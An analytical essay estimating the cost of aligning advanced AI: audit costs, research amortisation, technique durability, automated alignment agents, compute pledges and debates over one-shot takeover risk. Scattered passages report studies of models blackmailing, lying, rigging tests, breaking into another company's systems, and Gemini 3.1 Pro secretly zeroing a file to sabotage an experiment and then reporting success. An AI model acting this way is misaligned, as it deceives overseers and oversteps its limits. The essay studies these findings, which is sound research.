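The figures above allow a rough estimate for a large model. The assumptions below are invented except where they cite a source.

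- The model has a trillion parameters, 120 layers and 25,000 activations per layer. The developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- A chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Training then takes 83 million chip-hours and costs about $167 million.
- Each dictionary has a million features per layer and trains on 16 billion tokens, like the widest SAEs in Gemma Scope. The smaller audit uses one dictionary per layer, and the larger uses 15.
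- The cost of training an NLA grows in proportion to the model's parameters, starting from 576 chip-hours for Gemma 3. The smaller audit covers one layer, and the larger covers all 120.
- Auditors read 50 tokens from each transcript, using 500 tokens of description for each. The smaller audit covers 100,000 transcripts, and the larger covers a million.
- Researchers trace circuits for 1,000 prompts in the smaller audit and 10,000 in the larger. Each takes three hours, at $200 an hour.

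| Cost | Smaller audit (% of training cost) | Larger audit (% of training cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Training dictionaries | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Training NLAs | 0.03 | 3.1 |
| Running NLAs | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Researchers' time | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Total | 0.9 | 13.9 |

The estimate leaves out data storage, failed experiments, the research that produced the methods, and any retraining after a failed audit. Probes would add almost no compute. The total depends most on the number of features. If each layer needed ten million features instead of one million, the dictionaries alone would take 4.8% as much compute as training the model in the smaller audit and 72% in the larger. But a developer that skipped calculations for inactive features, as Google DeepMind did, could use much less.

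All of this is a development cost, so it wouldn't make the finished model slower or more expensive for customers. A developer could probably afford the smaller audit even in a competitive market.

### What if the audit misses something?

These percentages are the cost of running today's tools on a larger model, and they don't account for the possibility that those tools might miss the faults that matter. The hidden-objective exercise was in some ways easy, because the model behaved oddly enough to give auditors a place to start. A superhuman model with a hidden goal might not behave oddly.

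Hubinger's argument gives a reason to hope that inspection will keep working, but it doesn't show that the current tools will. An NLA describes activations in human language, and a superhuman model may use ideas that human language can't describe well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly worry that a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how it behaves, might be unable to put the trigger into words, even if other methods could detect it. *Putting up Bumpers* offers hope only for AI at about the level of human experts, and warns that a system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety could get around the tests in ways no human had thought of.

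Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden goal. It runs an audit that would find such a goal 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to 8.6%. An audit that caught 95% of such goals would lower it to about 0.6%, but nobody knows how to build one for a superhuman model, so the 0.9% and 13.9% in the table can't be used as estimates of its cost.

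## Is alignment paid for once or again with every model?

The audit estimate above leaves out the research that produced the tools. A developer can pay for that research once and use the tools on many models, but it has to run the audit again each time. Most alignment work divides in the same way. Let *F* be the cost of the research, *N* the number of models that share it, *C* the cost of developing one model without alignment, and *v* the further cost of aligning each model, as a share of *C*. The average alignment tax per model is then

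*F*/(*N* × *C*) + *v*.

Suppose a method costs $500 million to discover, and using it adds 2% to the cost of each model.

| Who shares the research | Number of models | Cost of each model | Research cost per model | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small developer | 2 | $50 million | 500% | 502% |
| A large developer | 5 | $1 billion | 10% | 12% |
| The whole industry | 100 | $1 billion | 0.5% | 2.5% |

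The small developer could never afford this research alone. The cost would be small for the industry as a whole, but someone has to pay it first. If the large developer funds the research and publishes the result, it pays 12% and its competitors pay 2%. It could avoid that disadvantage by keeping the method secret, but then the rest of the industry would have to repeat the research or go without the method.

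Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that people solve once from problems that keep coming back. Builders who learned to use fire-resistant materials could apply the same solution to much larger buildings. In computer security, each advance in technology gives attackers new ways in, so defenders have to keep working. Many problems fall in between. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every message slightly longer. In the formula, *v* is this permanent overhead.

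Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak and then fall to a steady level, because developers must do the research before they can benefit from it. He expects the peak to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. An average can hide such a peak. A tax that averages 2.5% across 100 models could still be hard to pay if the whole $500 million is due before the first model.

### What Leike's figures from GPT-3 show

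Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT took 5 to 20% of GPT-3's cost, and most of that work didn't depend on the model's size. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he says a language model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar effort. If the work came to 10% of GPT-3's cost, it would come to 1% for a model that cost ten times as much and 100% for one that cost a tenth as much. In practice the share probably falls more slowly because, as Leike notes, companies can justify larger alignment teams for more expensive models.

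OpenAI also had to spend some of the time only once. RLHF first took nine months, and each step needed debugging before the next could start. OpenAI could then reuse its data and code, which cut the process to three months for each later model.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They are one researcher's rough guess about one company's chatbots, whose answers people could judge for themselves.

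### Work for each generation, or one discovery

Leike also considered AI systems that do alignment research themselves. These systems have their own alignment tax if they need more computing power than unaligned ones to do the same research. He described two cases in which even a very high tax of this kind could be acceptable.

In the first, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. Suppose an unaligned AI could do this work for 1% of the new model's development cost. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times that amount, bringing the total to 11%. The developer can afford a very inefficient researcher because the job is small. If the job took 20% of the development cost before tax, the same tax would bring it to 220%.

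If a single discovery solves alignment for every later system, what matters is whether humanity could raise its total price in time. Suppose the discovery would cost $2 billion before tax and humanity could raise $100 billion. A 1,000% tax raises the price to $22 billion, which is still affordable. A tax that size would decide the outcome only if the price before tax were at least about a tenth of what humanity could raise. Nobody knows whether such a discovery is possible.

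### How losses could compound

Leike warned that the 11% figure holds only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's, because otherwise the losses compound.

Suppose each generation of aligned models needs 20% more computing to match an unaligned equivalent. If every generation starts afresh, the tax stays at 20%. If each generation inherits the previous one's loss and adds its own, the fifth needs 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as much computing as an unaligned equivalent. Small losses are much less dangerous, since 2% per generation compounds to only about 10% after five.

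A loss could pass from one generation to the next if a developer trains the new model on the old one's answers. It could also pass through research, because a less able AI researcher makes less progress on its successor. Developers can limit the first problem by using other training data, but the second is harder to avoid once AI does most of the research. The experiments on safety training compare a single model before and after that training, so they can't show whether either happens. If Young's theory is right, the accidental part of each new loss shrinks as models grow, so later generations should add less than earlier ones, though the fixed part would remain.

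Mistakes about safety can accumulate too. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps to produce the evidence that the next one is safe. For the plan to work, people must first establish that the earliest generation isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, and the gap in ability between generations must stay small. If each safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that five assessments are all right is 77%. To be 95% sure of all five, the developer needs about 99% confidence in each, and it has to pay for assessments that reliable every time.

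### How long do techniques last?

*N* counts only the models on which a method still works. For the large developer in the table, the $500 million of research costs 10% per model if the method lasts for five models and 25% if it lasts for two.

Anthropic's chat-based safety training stopped being enough in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues report that when the company trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using tools. This had worked for models that mostly chatted, but it didn't prepare Claude for tests in which it acted as an agent and could blackmail someone or sabotage their research.

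Anthropic first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which Claude also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Anthropic trained only two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Anthropic then turned to more general methods, such as the conversations about ethical dilemmas.

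Some of the old material was still useful. When Kutasov and colleagues varied the instructions in existing chat exercises for reinforcement learning and added descriptions of tools that were no use for the task, behaviour in the agent tests improved slightly faster. But they warn that companies are rapidly adding new kinds of tasks to reinforcement learning, so developers can't assume that standard alignment data will keep working as well as it has.

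Changing the training method can also weaken a technique. Baines and colleagues repeated their ship-assignment experiment with reinforcement learning instead of training on worked examples. The documents about the charter had increased charter-following by 34% after training on examples, but the increase was only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the rewards favoured harmless behaviour and the benefit persisted.

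Adding rules may also require new alignment work. The charter in Baines and colleagues' experiment had seven rules, and in one test the worked examples covered only five. The largest model learned those five fully. On the other two, which it knew only from the documents, it followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the documents. The benefit shrank further when the documents described those two rules in general terms instead of demonstrating them. A developer that adds a rule may therefore have to write demonstrations of it, and a superhuman model might need rules for situations that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

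Other evidence suggests that earlier safety training can protect a model during later training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces, so a model that never tries a harmful exploit isn't rewarded for it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared models of about seven billion parameters with and without earlier safety training. In one environment, the models without it learned harmful exploits, while similar models with it showed few or none. The direction of the effect depended on the environment's design, so a developer would have to check for this protection each time.

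Leike describes the most encouraging case in *Alignment is not solved*. Early models that were trained with a lot of reinforcement learning lied and rigged tests, and in early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. Anthropic responded with some new training examples, prompts and data for its reward model. Misbehaviour in the agent tests fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and was still that low in January 2026. Google's and OpenAI's models also became more aligned over the same period. So the improvement at Anthropic lasted even though the company changed the training that produced it, and the fixes were simple enough to replace without much trouble.

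After one problem was solved, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported others in models from several companies. In one simulation, an AI agent had objected to an experiment its team wanted to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, though they sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company's founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors.

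The researchers adjusted the scenarios to find failures, so these rates don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Some of the failures may also have existed earlier but gone unnoticed. Either way, a developer that kept using only the blackmail tests of 2025 would have missed them, so the search for new failures is a recurring cost.

Developers also have to check whether earlier alignment gains hold in each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5, though less than in Mythos 5.

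### AI agents repair ten failures

If developers must keep replacing their methods, the resources needed to find a new one matter a great deal. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of what is needed. In it, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repaired ten measurable failures in models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it for scoring. All five could see one another's results. The researchers forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

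The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before),

where 1 is a perfect score. If a model resists pressure to lie 40% of the time and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure by taking the geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero.

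| Failure | Gap closed by the best method (%) | Size of the larger model, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 | 2 times |
| Deception | 82 | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79 | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67 | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60 | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57 | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41 | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40 | 2.7 times |
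| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26 | 2 times |

Most of these scores are the best of 150 or more attempts, so luck accounts for part of them. The gains on tests hidden from the agents are better evidence.

The last column shows the larger models on which the methods still worked. Each needed its own training run but no new search. In the formula, the search is part of *F* and the retraining is part of *v*.

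The study could have missed some loss of ability. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the original model's. On a test of 300 questions with a score near 60%, that interval extends about 5.5 points either way, so a method that lowered the score by three or four points could still pass. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, says more cautiously that the methods largely preserved general ability. Nobody measured the effect on programming or long tasks.

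In another test of the approach, this time on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Its best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it worked directly on the ten failures in the audit, while production training has to cover many others. Sonnet 5 was also only a little weaker than the model it was improving, so the result is weak evidence about aligning a far more capable successor.

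The study did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is its most important gap on the question of how long techniques last. If they don't, the developer must repeat the repair after that training or do it last. A half-hour training run is easy to repeat, but finding a new method for each model would take more work.

### What happens to labour costs

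An agent in the study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the models. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours each therefore cost $960, as much as 6.4 hours of a researcher's time.

The agents also did well against 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is a large part of research. Starting from a human idea made no clear difference to the agents' results, although different starting points had helped the agents in the weak-to-strong study.

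Cheap agents can't reduce the cost of work that people still do. Suppose an alignment project takes researchers 1,000 hours and costs $150,000, and agents can do 800 hours of that work at the same speed. The agents cost $3,200 and the remaining human work costs $30,000, so the total cost falls by 78%. Even if the agents were free, it would fall by only 80%.

Much of the remaining work is deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues' agents began with failures that people had already defined and tests that people had already checked. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what alignment should mean and how to measure it. He notes that designing the tests is often the hardest part of experimental research, and that developers could automate the rest without automating test design. Tests also become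 too easy for more capable models, and a new or very rare failure may have no test at all.

People must also decide whether the evidence is good enough. In Bowkis and colleagues' account of early automation, agents run the experiments while people choose the goals, judge whether the results apply outside the laboratory and put together the overall safety assessment. Later, agents propose their own measures and write the assessments, while people review the work and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. This saves labour only if the reviewers can judge what they receive. Agents may produce far more research than people could, which may take longer to assess, and the extra studies may not make the evidence much more reliable because copies of the same model can share mistakes.

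Experiments may also become more expensive. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training, but they expect some harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. 150 half-hour attempts take 75 hours of training, or 15 hours when five agents work in parallel. If each attempt took three days, the same search would take the five agents 90 days. A developer could shorten the wait by running more attempts at once, but it would still have to pay for 450 days of computing, and pay again whenever a new model needed a new fix.

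## How much money and computing power has been pledged?

The best-known pledge is OpenAI's promise, in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over four years. A new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would try to solve the core technical problems by mid-2027. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to run it. This effort was separate from OpenAI's work on making current products such as ChatGPT safer.

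The promise covered only computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Daniel Filan that this meant all the computing the company could already use or had ordered. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as it bought more, Leike said it depended on how things went.

OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not only for the new team. In its announcement, OpenAI called the team its main bet on basic research but said it expected many others to contribute. Leike said the same to Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. For example, one team might develop a method and another might use most of the computing power to apply it to larger models.

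### Why 20%?

When Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% instead of 5% or 80%, Leike said the company wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious, but not so large that people might doubt it could keep the promise and still train leading models. He thought 20% was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly more than all the others combined.

These are reasons to think that 20% was credible and that the company could spare it, but Leike didn't claim that the work required that much. He told Filan that nobody really knew how much computing the project would need, and that it might be much less or much more than the amount promised.

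One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities even faster. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the promise would raise by far more than a factor of three. Leike's comparison makes sense if alignment needs a single discovery, but the listener's is more useful if every new model needs its own alignment work.

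### Four readings of the promise

Many people took the promise to mean 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. Wiblin's introduction to the interview described it that way, although he later asked Leike about the difference. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team didn't know how to calculate the amount. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

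For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year, all secured by July 2023, and that amount doubled every year, it would have 1,500 units in total over four years.

| Reading | Share of all computing in year 1 (%) | Share in year 4 (%) | Share over four years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
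| 20% of all computing, including later purchases | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The last reading gives alignment 15 times as much computing power as the second, although people could describe either as a 20% pledge. Only the first three readings fit what OpenAI wrote.

### What became of it

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. About 25 people were still on it. Six sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had a much smaller share of the ordinary research budget. Managers reviewed that budget every quarter and routinely rejected the team's requests for more between reviews. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

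The sources were anonymous, but their account fits Leike's public statement when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost much of his influence once Altman returned. One said the problem had existed from the start.

Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that no existing method was ready to run at scale, which could be a more innocent reason for a new alignment team to use little computing at first. But that wouldn't explain why managers refused the team's requests, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

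Two months later, Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024) published a letter asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The question left out the July 2023 limit and referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it was still keeping the promise, which it described as covering safety-related research over multiple years. Altman also restated the commitment in a post (NDTV, 2024).

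OpenAI replied that it had always meant the computing power for safety efforts across the company. In its original announcement, OpenAI did say it expected other teams to contribute, but it described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models as additional. The announcement therefore doesn't support counting every kind of safety work toward the pledge. If all of it counted, OpenAI could meet the target with work it would have done anyway.

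The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms of its pledge by using most of the computing power near the end. By then its total will probably be so much larger that it can easily spare 20% of the 2023 amount. Kahn's reporting shows that the company didn't give its main alignment team the promised support during the ten months the team existed, but not how much computing power other teams used for the same problem.

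### Proposals for a third or a quarter

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 others asked major technology companies and public funders to spend a larger share, at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets, on safety and ethical use. That share covers more than alignment, and it is calculated from the whole research budget, including salaries.

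They based the fraction on their judgment that safety funding should be comparable to capabilities funding. With a third of the budget, safety would get half as much as everything else combined. They also described the research they wanted, including work on oversight, robustness and interpretability, but didn't estimate its cost.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, LessWrong contributor ptd (2026) proposes that AI developers commit to spending 25% of their compute on safety by the time their models score 205 on ECI, an index of AI capabilities. The 25% is based on nuclear plants, which often spend at least 20 to 30% of their capital costs on safety. GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on ECI, and AI better than top human experts would score an estimated 210, so the commitment would take effect shortly before developers reached that level. The share would then rise.

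The 205-point threshold is also based on the comparison with nuclear power. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. ptd assumes that the danger doubles with every five points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 would multiply the danger by about 150, which would turn a $3–6 billion attack into one costing $450–900 billion.

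ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's space probes and Kokotajlo's cars, because the answer depends on the industry someone chooses. Nuclear engineers also know what their safety budget has to buy, such as containment buildings and backup cooling, whereas nobody has a comparable list for superhuman AI. ptd calls 25% obviously not enough and proposes it because companies might actually agree to it. It is therefore another estimate of what developers could afford.

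### What developers spend

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI systems used about 12% of that computing. If everything that wasn't safety work improved capabilities, Anthropic spent about $6.40 of computing on safety for every $100 on capabilities.

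That is slightly above the range Alfour predicted in 2022 and near the bottom of Christiano's, although both men forecast shares of investment, not computing. One week may also be unrepresentative, since a company that runs a large safety evaluation one month and a large training run the next could report very different percentages without changing its priorities.

Computing shares leave out salaries, and some alignment work needs many people and few chips. In 2023, Leike told Filan that his team, which worked on aligning superintelligence, had about 20 members and would probably have no more than 100 by 2027. More than a hundred other people at OpenAI, possibly hundreds, were doing what the company had once called practical alignment, such as improving RLHF for ChatGPT. Counting both groups gives at least six times as many alignment staff as counting only Leike's team.

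Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited figures every two weeks. They aim to verify a slowdown, so they would count research as "non-capabilities" only if it did very little to make AI more capable. Research that improved both safety and capability would count as capabilities research. RLHF and the other techniques that may have a negative alignment tax therefore wouldn't count as safety work, however much they improved alignment.

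A company's safety share also depends on whether it is measured against all computing or only research computing. In a hypothetical example, Dean and Larsen give non-capabilities research 4% of a company's computing and capabilities research 64%. That 4% is about 6% of research computing, because the company's total also includes serving customers, idle chips and classifiers that check for misuse. The classifiers use another 4%, so counting them as safety work would double the safety share of all computing.

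A company under pressure to raise its percentage could relabel projects instead of changing them. Dean and Larsen propose having auditors examine the company's records and publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to verify a cut in capabilities research from 66% of computing to 20%. But if the error were six percentage points of all computing, it would be larger than the share for non-capabilities research in their example.

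### Grants from governments and charities

Researchers outside the companies have much less money. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) from governments, companies and charities, for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. That was about an eighth of the cost of the training run in the audit estimate above. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, announced about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research, which includes alignment and other topics.

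Small grants can still pay for important work. The automated weak-to-strong study cost about $18,000, so £15 million could fund roughly a thousand projects of that size. But that sum couldn't pay for many experiments on frontier models. Outside researchers would need a company to provide the models and computing power.

### From a budget to an estimate

The table uses each figure's own base, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

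| Figure | Share | Base | Work covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise, July 2023 | 20% | Computing secured by July 2023, spent over four years | Aligning superintelligence | Large enough to look serious, small enough to keep training leading models |
| Bengio, Hinton and others, October 2023 | At least 33% | AI research budgets | Safety and ethical use | Comparison with capabilities funding |
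| ptd, November 2026 | 25%, then rising | Computing, once AI reaches 205 points | Safety | Nuclear plants' capital costs |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | Research computing in one week | Safety | Company's estimate of actual use |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% extra | Computing for the work it monitors | Monitoring | Cost of one system |

The last row is separate from the 2023 promise. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system covers OpenAI's riskiest work and that the company won't pass the cost on to customers. A monitored job that used 100 units of computing now uses 120. If the system covered 30% of OpenAI's computing, its total would rise by 6%.

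OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI's decision to accept a delay when a major competitor did not is better evidence that it is willing to accept an alignment tax than a promise about the next four years.

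The monitoring figure is also closer to an estimate of required cost, because it is the price of a particular job. But it covers only part of what OpenAI considers necessary, since *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also lists security for the company's research systems and further alignment research. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, OpenAI may also have to pay for other checks.

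Without such a list of work, we can't tell whether a pledge is enough. A $2 billion pledge for alignment would be four times what is needed if the work costs $500 million, but only a tenth if it costs $20 billion. If nobody knows how to do the work, extra computing power may not help. Leike told Wiblin that "we've mostly won" if all that remains is to ask for more chips.

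## What if the problem is unsolved and has no known price?

No method is currently known to align superhuman AI, so nobody can calculate the alignment tax, and buying more chips would not be enough. Even Leike, one of the more hopeful researchers, calls aligning superintelligence "an unsolved problem" in *Alignment is not solved*.

A developer that knows alignment will double its costs can decide whether to pay. If the price is unknown, it might spend twice its budget and still have nothing it can safely use. It could decline to build the system, but then it would lose all the system's benefits. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) accepts this loss in the worst case, stating that developers must not build or deploy very advanced AI if the problem turns out to be "essentially unsolvable".

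### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah's diagram of how hard alignment might be has five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Hubinger places alignment at the easy end if developers only have to train away faults they can readily detect, such as cheating on tests. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives rough figures for the work that went into the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP, and for AI safety and alignment research so far.

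| Problem | Work (person-years) | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 over about 200 years | Ordinary engineering and inspection |
| Apollo, with the rocketry before it | 3.3–3.7 million over 69 years | A large programme |
| P versus NP | 6,000–60,000, including 3,000–6,000 so far | A discovery that money may not buy in time |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 over 25 years | Unknown |

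AI models produced most of these estimates, and the total for P versus NP depends on an arbitrary guess about how far mathematicians have got. But the estimates do show how the kind of resources needed changes along the scale. Boiler inspectors did about two-thirds of the work on steam engine safety, and they had to keep doing it as long as people used boilers. Apollo cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, which a government could decide to spend. P versus NP may need no more work than steam engine safety did, but few people can do it, so a government couldn't solve it just by hiring a hundred thousand engineers.

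The essay guesses that alignment is 10 to 20% done and harder than steam engine safety, but probably easier than Apollo. If researchers have done 10,000 person-years of work, near the middle of the range, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. At an invented $300,000 per person-year, the remaining work would cost $12–27 billion, far less than Apollo.

That calculation divides the work done by the share of the problem it has solved. If most present research won't carry over to superhuman AI and the true share is 1%, the total rises to a million person-years. If the share is zero, the calculation gives no estimate. People who place alignment near P versus NP in difficulty often believe the share is zero or close to it, and think that progress depends on an idea that few or no researchers are working on.

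The writer doubts that a single idea will be decisive, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing weak points. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) agrees and recommends "defense in depth", in which several imperfect protections each catch failures that the others miss. But precautions sometimes depend on a discovery. Engineers needed thermodynamics to make steam engines safe, although it took only 500 to 1,200 person-years to develop.

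The comparison with P versus NP also leaves out the difficulty of checking a solution. A computer can check a formal proof, so mathematicians would know when they had solved the problem. Researchers who found a method for aligning superhuman AI might have no comparable way to confirm that it worked.

### Why the first real test may allow no retry

Engineers made steam engines safer partly by studying the ones that exploded. Early submarines also often crashed, flooded or blew up, and Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that these failures helped the field mature. They argue that developers of superhuman AI can't rely on learning this way, because nobody would survive the most important failure.

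The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes the period before AI can kill everyone or resist changes to its goals from the period after. Developers can test their methods safely only in the earlier period, but the methods have to work in the later one. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an example from the book's online resources. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would be a safe dictator, so you make him mock dictator of a town, and he behaves well. His behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

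Researchers could try to make an AI believe it had a real chance to take over. To know whether the imitation was good enough, they would need an accurate theory of how the AI thinks. They would also need to know how its thinking would change as it became superintelligent or built its own successors.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses the Viking 1 Mars lander to answer people who expect developers to correct mistakes after launch. NASA designed the lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

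Yudkowsky also describes the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause is that fuel and oxidizer vapour leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth would have exactly reproduced those 11 months.

Many researchers reply that AI improves gradually, so its failures should grow gradually too. One participant in the *non-review* discussion imagined a long series of Bobs who work as interns, then managers, then mayors. For a disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He believes developers can fail many times and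 recover, because progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

Others in the discussion answered that an AI capable of taking over would realize it was foolish to reveal its plans early. Developers might improve their monitoring after every failure they catch, but they wouldn't learn whether it catches a real takeover attempt until such an attempt could succeed.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. In the LessWrong comments on *Irretrievability*, several readers agreed that developers learn something from earlier systems, and that the dispute is about whether they learn enough. One reader distinguished a deadline from a single try. If people fire rockets at an approaching asteroid, building them faster may leave time for a second attempt. But nobody can see whether a shield close to Earth works until the asteroid arrives, so extra money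 can only improve the preparation. Aligning a superintelligence that could prevent further attempts is like building the shield.

A first attempt can succeed, as when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon after earlier missions had rehearsed much of the flight. The lack of a retry is a good reason to expect a larger alignment tax, but it doesn't prove that the tax is too large for developers to bear. That depends on how closely they can rehearse the real conditions, which we can't infer from space flight. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions it leaves open.

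### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still ahead

Hubinger has a more specific argument, based on how developers train current models. In early 2024 he described three ways that training might make a model seriously misaligned, and he returned to them in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

| Source of misalignment | Chance of being catastrophic, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
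|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | No new figure; seen so far only in an easy form |
| Reinforcement learning on long-term tasks in the world | 20–25% | No new figure; still the most concerning |

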